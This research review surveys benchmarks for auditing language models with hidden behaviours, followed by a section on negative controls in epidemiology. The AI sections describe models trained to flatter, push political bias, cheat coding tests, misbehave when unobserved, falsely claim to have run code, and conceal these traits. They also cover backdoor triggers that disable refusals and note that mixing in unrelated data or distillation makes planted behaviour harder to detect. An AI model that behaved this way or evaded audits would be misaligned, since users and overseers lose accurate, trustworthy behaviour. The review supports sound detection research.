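Asking for explanations worked better than any tool when the explanations were faithful. The 81.8% result may understate what questioning could achieve, because the researchers cut each explanation off after ten tokens, which is probably too short for a rule with three or four conditions. With misleading explanations, the auditor did slightly worse than with the examples alone. It named fields from the false rule in 21.8% of cases, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

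Without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. The plain gradient helped less, and none of the other internal tools beat the examples alone by more than half a percentage point in any of the three groups.

Relevance patching improved field F1 by 16.8 points, far more than it improved accuracy. An auditor can know which fields matter without knowing how the model combines them or where the cut-offs lie. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, and ten examples give little information about most of them. On those trees, relevance patching raised the share of named fields that were correct from 50% to 81%. Random guesses would be correct 40% of the time, because four of the ten fields matter. Accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

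These gains depend on how well GPT-5.1 uses the ten examples. The theoretical limit applies to ideal predictors, but a real auditor can also benefit from a tool that shows what the examples already imply. Zhong and colleagues tested a simple program that generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the examples and takes a vote among the rest. Without access to the network, it reached 77.1% without explanations, 76.3% with faithful ones and 78.5% with misleading ones.

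Relevance patching beats that program by 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points, and the plain gradient beats the program only in the first group. Unlike the auditor, the program is given the fact that the rule is a tree. Still, a better analysis of the model's answers could have provided much of the apparent benefit of looking inside it. Relevance patching does seem to add new information about the fields, because the program's field F1 without explanations was 68.0, ten points lower.

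Internal access was most useful when examples were scarce. With only three examples, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than using the examples alone in the groups with no explanations or misleading explanations. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, try to build a better auditor. After 78 versions and about 25 hours, its best version scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching.

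### What each tool reads

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores the tools gave to individual fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Each field is a positive control in the models whose rule includes it and a negative control in the others, which repeats the two-by-two design for every field.

An analysis of the five fields that take one of two values, such as new or used, measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on which field it was scoring, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the rule.

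| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance patching** | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| **Gradient** | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| **Logit lens** | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| **Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features** | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| **Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient** | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Descriptions of the most distinctive autoencoder features mentioned the car's condition 123 times on average when condition was part of the rule and 110 times when it wasn't. An auditor who saw those mentions would reasonably suspect that condition mattered, even when they appeared only because the model was reading about cars. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tools mostly reflect how a model represents the task, while gradients track what it does with each field.

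Even the best tool's results could be hard to interpret for a single case. One model output "yes" for used cars and "no" for new ones. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave condition a score of 7.85, price 6.82 and year 4.80. Condition was the correct field, but its lead was small enough that the auditor needed the average over ten cases. For the same car, the logit lens showed a "yes" forming about halfway through the network, but not the reason for it.

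The test may underrate sparse autoencoders. The scores depend on short, automatically written descriptions of the features, so a useful feature with a poor description counts as a failure. The autoencoders were also trained on the original Gemma 2 rather than the fine-tuned copies. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the copies closer to the original, but it didn't help. Other researchers have asked whether these autoencoders outperform random ones at all.

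Pando also suits attribution methods unusually well, because every rule concerns fields that appear as particular words in the input, and attribution methods score those words. A tendency to flatter people isn't tied to particular input words in this way.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours of that vaguer kind by fine-tuning versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter users, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they work at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models, and trained the models not to disclose their behaviour when asked.

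The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from tools that had an additional language model write many varied prompts, run them on the target and return the answers:

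| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Text completion:** the target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| **User sampling:** the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| **Prefilling:** the target continues a reply whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |

The same three techniques were no better than chat when the auditor had to write its own prompts. The auditor often didn't use them, and it left text completion untried in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

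Tools that read or changed the target's activations raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the auditor's success was three to four points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The training method had a large effect on the results, with average success ranging from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

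Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. In one version of this target, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor found features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked follow-up questions and succeeded in eight runs. Text completion and prefilling with machine-written prompts each succeeded in 15 runs.

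AuditBench's comparison isn't quite fair to the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder took its activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the prompts for the best questioning tools could be tailored to the auditor's suspicions. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws may leave little trace in the activations from a generic prompt. Pando avoids this problem by giving every tool the same ten inputs. AuditBench is closer to a real investigation, but it can't separate the value of a tool from that of the prompts it was run on.

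Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor often failed to reach the correct answer even when a tool gave it useful evidence. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

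Other tools produced false leads. One adds a direction associated with honesty to the target model's activations. The altered models often generated false confessions of misbehaviour, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%.

That is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but the benchmark doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An auditor with ten guesses can also be right by luck. For example, it could list flattery without any evidence, because flattery is an obvious thing to suspect in any chatbot. Running the same auditor on the original Llama model, and counting how often its guesses matched each of the 14 behaviours, would show how much of the 35.5% comes from detecting the planted behaviours and how much from guessing common faults.

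### Recovering a planted trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes the clean models that AuditBench lacks. It has about 800 backdoored language models and a clean counterpart for every configuration. In some backdoored models, adding the token "pls" to a harmful request stops the model from refusing it. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for and can inspect the weights, but doesn't know the trigger and isn't given a clean model for comparison.

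The simplest method worked best. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to construct a prompt that produces the behaviour never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are other inputs that get past the model's safety training.

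Ranking the trigger first among the candidates can be a weaker result than it sounds. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also flipped the label, so the trigger hardly stood out. The researchers also made sure that the trigger was among the candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used in training, which a real auditor couldn't do without knowing more about the attack.

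To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much a change in the model's weights would affect the link between the input and the model's refusal. A planted trigger tends to weaken that link more than a jailbreak does. They kept only the tokens that reduced the measure to 80% or less of its usual value, which removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the paper's methods section sets the cut-off at 70%, so the filter needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand. In an earlier blog post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that a version of this approach recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

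Triggers based on meaning are harder to define, and even harder to recover. One model trained to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore report "Barack Obama" as a trigger that works, even though nobody planted it.

### Looking for behaviours that a model learns too easily

Another method tests for a suspected behaviour without looking for its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable parameters to change. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. They divide the behaviour score after this restricted training by the score after training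 all the trainable parameters, so a ratio of 1 means the restriction made no difference.

The test used five pairs of models. One model in each pair was trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review its responses, and the other to always behave well. Ten common techniques for extracting hidden behaviour, such as supplying the start of a reply, couldn't distinguish the two. Restricted training could, because when 5% of the parameters could change, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs.

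For seven AuditBench behaviours planted in the smaller Qwen3-14B, the method also distinguished the altered model from the original. The training examples were only related to each hidden behaviour, so an auditor doesn't need to guess the behaviour exactly. But the original model had none of the fine-tuning used to plant the behaviours, and that fine-tuning might itself make a model easier to retrain. A copy fine-tuned on harmless conversations, like the control used for the five pairs, would be a better control.

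Kane and colleagues ran a test without planted behaviours on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable parameters, it scored 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. A large search for prompts had failed to elicit either of the last two. These results are encouraging, but safety training may make those two behaviours harder to teach to any model, whether or not it has a hidden tendency towards them.

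Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates. The auditor must also supply examples of the behaviour, so the method can only test for behaviours the auditor already suspects.

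## Whether planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones

Suppose a tool finds a planted behaviour in nine models out of ten, and an engineer wants to use that figure to estimate how often it would find a natural defect. She has to assume that planted and natural defects leave similar evidence for the tool to detect. She can't check this directly, because the natural defects she most wants to find are still unknown.

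Planted defects can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If planting leaves extra evidence, the tool will do worse on natural defects than on the test. It will do better on natural defects if the planted ones are fainter or better hidden. Most of the research so far concerns extra evidence, and most of it is about language models.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset about one subject. They call the result a model organism. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes an early case in which Slocum trained models to treat false claims as true, hoping to use them to test auditing methods. The claims sometimes appeared in conversations that had little to do with them. An informal logit lens analysis suggested that the claims were active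 inside the model before anyone had asked a relevant question, which made the models too easy to audit.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 model organisms, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They looked for the traces in three steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text.
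2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts: δⱼ = average of (hⱼ fine-tuned − hⱼ original).
3. Translate δⱼ into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. Adding a direction in this way is called steering.

Even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative position were relevant to it, depending on the model. One model had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

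GPT-5, acting as the auditor, then identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models when given these readings and up to five prompts, compared with 39% when given 50 prompts and no readings. *Diff Mining*, which compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations, also finds traces of the fine-tuning on unrelated text.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by always favoring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's activations. Error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried, and error on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected from overfitting.

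Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces, so a defect that a model picks up from a small part of a varied dataset would probably not show up this way.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, even at one unrelated example for every ten about the planted facts. With equal amounts of each, the auditor mostly failed. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces faded fastest. Some of the weakening could therefore have come from poorer learning rather than better hiding. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare models that show the planted behaviour equally often.

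### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built such a set. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, and adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method they had used. They measured this on 435 relevant prompts per model. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the rates were:

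| Planted behaviour | Rate in the original model | Rate after planting |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats one of eight false facts about baking cakes** | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| **Favours Italian food when discussing food** | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| **Brings up submarines when discussing the military** | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

On unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. The training methods used three kinds of data:

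- **Preference pairs:** the model sees two responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the one that shows the behaviour.
- **Transcripts:** the model learns to imitate responses that show it.
- **Synthetic documents:** the model reads invented articles, advertisements and so on that convey the behaviour indirectly.

Szablewski and colleagues applied each of these to a finished model, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they took the model from before its preference training and reran that whole stage with the planted examples included, as less than 2.5% of the data. This integrated method is the closest to how a flaw in a large training set might produce a defect.

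Applying the seven methods to three behaviours and two base models gives 42 models. Repeats with reordered or regenerated training data bring the total to 61.

The researchers also trained 96 student models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's responses. Each student started from a clean copy of the base model its teacher didn't use, so an OLMo student learned from a Gemma teacher. Most teachers had a planted behaviour, and the rest had only received instructions to show it.

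The main tools were steering, the logit lens, a variant called the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All four operated on the difference between the planted model and the model it came from.

### How much the training method mattered

The logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models show how far the scores can differ when the behaviour is about equally common. The last column gives the average probability the lens assigned at the final layer to words related to the behaviour.

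| Training method | Responses that bring up submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated preference pairs** | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| **Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data** | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| **Preference pairs only** | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| **Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data** | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| **Transcripts only** | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The scores differ by a factor of 20, and the model that brought up submarines most often had the lowest one.

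With activation oracles and steering, the integrated models scored lowest or second lowest for every behaviour, but the ranking of the training methods otherwise varied by behaviour. The one exception to the integrated models' low ranking came with the logit lens, where the integrated model scored highest for Italian food. This is weak evidence because the score was only 2.4% and came from a layer where the researchers describe the Italian-food scores as no better than noise.

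Changing the base model also sometimes changed how the methods ranked. Regenerating the submarine training data with a language model generally made the behaviour harder to find, though the behaviour appeared about as often. Reordering the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to read, so the results had less room to vary.

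Sheshadri and colleagues had already found large differences between training methods in AuditBench, but they hadn't matched how often the behaviours appeared. Stronger behaviours might therefore have explained some of those differences.

### Mixing and distillation

Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding, even though Szablewski and colleagues used ten times as much unrelated data as the smallest amount that had worked before.

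Matching may explain part of the conflict. Training on preference pairs used about 6,750 cake examples for the mixed cake model and 2,688 for the unmixed one, so the extra training that restored the behaviour could also have restored the trace. But the mixed submarine model was trained on slightly fewer submarine examples than the unmixed one, so matching can't explain the whole conflict.

Distillation had a much clearer effect. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students distilled from trained teachers. The average rate was lower in students for every behaviour and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points. Among students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned from preference pairs.

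The last figure may be little more than noise. As a negative control, the researchers judged models trained on one behaviour as if they had a different one. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.4% at one of the two layers they used and zero at the other.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder to read because they never see the artificial training data and learn the behaviour only from their teacher's normal way of writing. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

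The matching also covers only how often a behaviour appears. Two models could both mention submarines in 75% of their responses, one in passing and the other at length. In *The model organism lottery*, a forum post about an earlier version of the study, the researchers say they suspect such differences remain.

Even if the matching were perfect, the study couldn't show which figure is closer to the truth for natural defects, because it has no natural defect for comparison. A student is harder to read than its teacher, but that doesn't necessarily make its defect more natural. The study does show that a detection rate measured on models from one training method can't be assumed to hold for another method, let alone for defects that nobody planted.

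### Testing tools on behaviours nobody planted

One way around the problem is to start with natural behaviours and find their causes by experiment. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CHIVE, which collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A language model picks out behaviours that seem odd. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

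In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept only the claims that were clearly true, with a measured change of at least 50 points, or clearly false, with a change of at most 15. The false claims work as negative controls because they come from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying.

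An auditor, with or without a tool, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The tools are activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation. The table gives each auditor's AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Auditor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
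|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any auditor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were similar.

The auditors did use the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the auditor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the auditor had leaned towards the right answer.

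Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they add something that doesn't belong. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation already, along with many things that had no effect. The tool has to show which of these caused the behaviour, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link outright for only three of 479 true claims.

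### What the natural test gains and loses

CHIVE avoids the traces of narrow fine-tuning because nobody fine-tuned the models to misbehave, but it gives up a complete answer in exchange. The researchers know what each edit did, but they don't treat the investigator's explanation of the behaviour as correct, since it may leave out other causes. The test also excludes behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses or have no clear cause in the prompt, so a hidden goal that rarely affects what a model writes wouldn't qualify.

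The tasks also differ. In most planted tests, the auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, while in CHIVE the auditor is given both the behaviour and a possible cause and has to judge whether they are connected. The poor results could therefore be due to the task rather than to the behaviours being natural. Pando supports this reading. Its rules were planted, but the auditor had to predict individual answers, and the sparse autoencoder didn't help there either.

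Karvonen and colleagues argue that judging proposed causes matters more than suggesting them, because language models are already good at suggesting them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. The published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Guessing from a description works for puzzling answers, but nobody would guess a fixation on submarines from a description of a model that seems normal, so finding an unsuspected behaviour still requires a tool that can suggest it.

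### Whether failure on an easy test is informative

Defenders of planted tests can accept that the plants are too easy and still find the tests useful. If every natural defect is at least as hard to find as the planted ones, then

detection rate on natural defects ≤ detection rate on planted defects

and the planted result is an upper limit. A good score would prove little, but a bad one would rule a tool out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends measurable stand-in tasks more generally, as a way for researchers to avoid fooling themselves. Its examples include both finding the hidden goal of a model organism and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar case for their own test: they consider failure on it a bad sign for cases where nobody can check the answer.

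The upper limit holds only if planted defects are easier for the tool to find than natural ones, and for several reasons they might not be.

*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives flattery and weakness to jailbreaks as examples of natural defects that researchers can readily detect from a model's inputs and outputs. The AuditBench models, by contrast, were trained not to confess, so a questioning method that fails on them might work well on a model that never learned to hide anything. But an auditor who can see a defect in ordinary conversation has little need for tools that examine a model's internals.

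Natural defects might also leave strong internal traces. One commenter on the post by Cloud and Slocum argued that all training after the first stage is narrow, and that the resulting oddities show up in the leading companies' models too. Cloud and Slocum suggest that a future model's tendency to scheme might be active even when the model has no opportunity to scheme. If natural defects do leave such traces, a planted defect that is easy to read from a model's internals would be a realistic imitation of them.

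A planted defect can also be too weak to test a tool fairly. The Italian-food models favoured Italian food in roughly one response in eight, compared with one in 33 for the original model. A tool that misses this could still find a defect that affects most responses.

Sparse autoencoders are at a particular disadvantage with planted defects, because researchers usually train them on the original model, as in Pando. If a model had a natural defect, the autoencoder's training data would have included that defect's activations. In the Lottery study, only one of 12 planted Gemma models scored above the noise level with a sparse autoencoder on unrelated prompts. This is a poor result for a test that included the original model for comparison, but the method might do better with a natural defect.

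A tool's failure to find a planted defect is more informative if researchers show that the defect was easy to find. If a second tool recovers the defect from the same model and inputs, the first tool missed evidence that was available to it. Pando meets this condition because relevance patching identified many of the planted fields from the same inputs that the sparse autoencoder had.

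## Negative controls and falsification tests in epidemiology

An engineer looking for a defect that nobody planted has no known answer to check results against, and epidemiologists usually have the same problem. They want to know what a drug, a vaccine or a pollutant does to people, but often they can only observe who received it and what happened next. The people who choose a vaccine may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their health. Such a difference, called a confounder, can make a useless vaccine look protective. One way to look for confounding is to run the same analysis on a second question whose true answer is already known to be "no effect".

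### Deaths before the flu season

Studies of US health-plan records reported that flu vaccination prevented 47% of deaths from all causes among elderly people living at home, according to *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations*. Flu doesn't kill enough people for this to be plausible. Fireman, Lee and colleagues studied elderly Californians over nine flu seasons in *Influenza vaccination and mortality* (2009). Deaths rose by an average of 7.8% while flu was circulating, and about 63% of people had been vaccinated. Even if all the extra deaths had occurred among the unvaccinated 37%, flu would have caused at most about a sixth of the deaths in that group.

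*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested for confounding directly. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each flu season. A vaccine can't prevent flu deaths when there is no flu, so the two groups should have had the same risk outside the season. These were the relative risks, where 1 means no difference and 0.39 means that vaccinated people had 39% of the risk of unvaccinated people:

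| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Death from any cause** | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| **Hospital stay for pneumonia or flu** | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The flu vaccine appeared most protective before it could have had any effect, probably because relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated. The University of Bristol's *Benefits of flu vaccine substantially overestimated says study* reports a related comparison of 252 people who died during a flu season with 572 others of the same age. People who needed help with walking or bathing were more likely to die and less likely to have had the vaccine.

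The 2006 study tried to correct for differences in health by using diagnoses in medical records, but this moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) describes two biases that could explain why. People with chronic diseases are more likely to get the vaccine, which makes it look less effective than it is, but so are people in better general health, which makes it look more effective. Medical records list chronic diseases but often not frailty, so the correction probably removed the first bias and left the second. Nine of the 23 studies in the review still showed significant "effects" outside the flu season after such corrections.

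The pre-season figure can't be used to correct the one for the flu season, because the bias changes over time. Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increased deaths by 44%, but this assumes that the bias is constant. In weeks without flu, Fireman and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.34 in early November, 0.56 in January, 0.67 in April and 0.76 in August. The bias probably fades because many of the people who were too ill to get vaccinated die in the first few months.

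Fireman and colleagues used this whole curve as their baseline and measured how far the weeks with flu departed from it. They estimated that the vaccine prevented 4.6% of all deaths during those weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 8.3%. By a rough calculation from their figures, that is about half the deaths flu would otherwise have caused among vaccinated people. So the vaccine probably saved lives, even though the original analysis failed its negative control badly.

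Researchers can use the same control to check whether a correction has worked. In a later study, vaccinated people appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season. This difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for frailty, according to the medical news publisher MDedge.

### Outcomes, exposures and the shared bias

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. There are two kinds, depending on which half of the comparison the researchers replace:

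- A **negative control outcome** is something that the exposure can't affect. In the flu study, the exposure is vaccination, the outcome of interest is death during the flu season, and the negative control outcome is death before it.
- A **negative control exposure** is something that can't affect the outcome. In an invented example, researchers could compare deaths among people who did and didn't go for a routine eye test. If the eye test seemed to prevent as many deaths as the vaccine, they would suspect that both figures reflected the health of the people who turn up for appointments.

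*Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) describes a real example of the second kind, from a study of sea water at a Californian beach. Among swimmers who swallowed water, a tenfold increase in certain bacteria raised the odds of diarrhoea by 74%. The researchers ran the same analysis on people who had been at the beach on the same days but stayed out of the water, and so swallowed none. These people resembled the swimmers and answered the same questions, but their odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.32.

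A valid negative control must lack the causal effect and share the sources of bias with the main comparison. Lipsitch and colleagues set these two conditions, and Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) restate them in *Negative controls and how to use them*.

Epidemiologists often draw these conditions as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the flu study, one arrow runs from frailty to vaccination, because frail people get the vaccine less often, and another from frailty to death during the season. The study tests whether there is also an arrow from vaccination to death during the season. The negative control outcome, death before the season, has an arrow from frailty but none from vaccination. Any association between vaccination and these earlier deaths must then come through frailty. If frailty had no arrow to the earlier deaths, the control would show no association however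 badly frailty distorted the main result.

In a causal diagram, a good negative control outcome should have the same arrows as the main outcome, except the one from the exposure. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* adds that the timing should match too, which matters when a bias fades over the year.

Real controls often meet the conditions only approximately. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines*, a study of a covid vaccine in elderly people, used deaths from all causes as the negative control outcome. Deaths were less than half as common among vaccinated people. The first condition doesn't strictly hold, because a covid vaccine can prevent some deaths. But the researchers had expected roughly equal death rates, and they took the gap as a sign of bias.

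*Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2024) found that a problem specific to negative control exposures is common in economics. One of its examples is a study of whether US food aid increases conflict in recipient countries. The study used the size of the US wheat harvest as a source of variation in aid, since bigger harvests lead to more aid. But the weather affects harvests and might also affect conflict in some other way. Orange production served as a control because it depends on similar weather but doesn't go into food aid.

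However, orange harvests rise and fall with wheat harvests. If wheat affects conflict through aid, orange harvests will correlate with conflict even when the study is sound. The solution is to hold the wheat harvest constant and check whether the orange harvest still predicts conflict. Only 19% of the papers that Danieli and colleagues surveyed reported doing this. When the researchers reran some published tests correctly, the false problems disappeared.

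### Selection and measurement

Arnold and colleagues extended negative controls from confounding to two other sources of bias. One is **selection bias**, which arises from how people enter or leave a study. For example, researchers studied whether certain medicines cause pneumonia, using patients who had been in hospital. Older patients with several illnesses are more likely to go to hospital and also take more medicines. As a negative control exposure, the researchers used a type of antidepressant that they thought couldn't cause pneumonia. It was also associated with pneumonia, which made the associations for the other medicines suspect.

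**Measurement bias** arises when errors in the data differ between groups. In a study of childhood infections and multiple sclerosis, researchers worried that patients would remember their medical history better than healthy people, so they also asked about broken arms, concussions and tonsil operations. Patients reported more of these as well, which suggested a difference in memory.

A randomised trial can have measurement bias too. In one trial, safer drinking water reduced parent-reported diarrhoea in children by 36%. The parents knew which families had received the safer water and might have wanted to please the researchers, so the researchers also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, neither of which fell. Arnold and colleagues point out that parents might still have misreported diarrhoea alone if they understood that the water was supposed to prevent it and not ear infections.

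A negative control that works for one bias may work poorly for another. A study of whether cholesterol-lowering statins increase the risk of diabetes used stomach ulcers as the control outcome. Arnold and colleagues present this control as a check on selection bias, because ulcers share some risk factors with diabetes. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, examine it as a check on detection bias. People who start taking statins may see their doctors more often, which gives doctors more chances to find diabetes. Ulcers are only a partial check on this bias, because they usually hurt and patients seek care for them anyway, whereas doctors often find diabetes through routine screening.

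Núñez and Matthews also give an example of a useless control. Researchers used bone fractures as the control in a study of high blood potassium, which usually has no symptoms and shows up only in a blood test. Fractures are found without routine blood tests, so another routine laboratory measurement, such as cholesterol, would have been better. The safest choice may be the main outcome itself, measured before the exposure could have taken effect, such as covid infections in the first two weeks after vaccination.

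### Choosing the tests in advance

In *Prespecified Falsification End Points* (2013), Prasad and Jena proposed that researchers who look for rare harms in large databases should also name some implausible effects beforehand and test for those. Their main example, quoted in The Incidental Economist's blog post *Methods*, is a class of heartburn drugs that several studies had linked to pneumonia. The link was plausible because less stomach acid might let bacteria grow. But other analyses linked the same drugs to chest pain, urinary infections, osteoarthritis, flare-ups of rheumatoid arthritis and blood clots in the legs. A drug is unlikely to cause all of these, so Prasad and Jena concluded that the link with pneumonia probably wasn't causal either.

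Naming the tests in advance keeps an analyst with many possible controls from reporting only those that came out well, or from deciding after a failure that the implausible effect was plausible all along. Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers also decide beforehand what counts as a null result.

### What each result justifies

If a negative control shows an association, something is wrong with the analysis or the control, but the result alone doesn't identify the fault. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) note in *Negative controls* that a control meant to detect confounding may show an association because of selection or measurement error instead, and that the bias in the main result may be too small to matter. A failed control also doesn't disprove the main effect, as the later estimate for the flu vaccine illustrates.

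If a negative control shows no association, the main analysis may be sound. Bots and colleagues list three other explanations: the control may have too few cases to reveal a bias, two biases may cancel out, or the control may not share the bias that affects the main result.

Two of these explanations could apply to a study that defended the flu vaccine's apparent benefits. Its researchers compared hospital stays from June to September, when there was little flu. The medical magazine Patient Care reported an odds ratio of 1.0 for the summer of 1999, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.28. Although the estimate is null, the interval is wide enough to include a spurious 22% reduction in the odds. The bias would also be hardest to see in summer. In the 2006 study, the relative risk of a hospital stay was 0.72 before the flu season but rose to 0.95 after it. A summer control could therefore show no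 difference between the groups even if they had differed greatly in the autumn.

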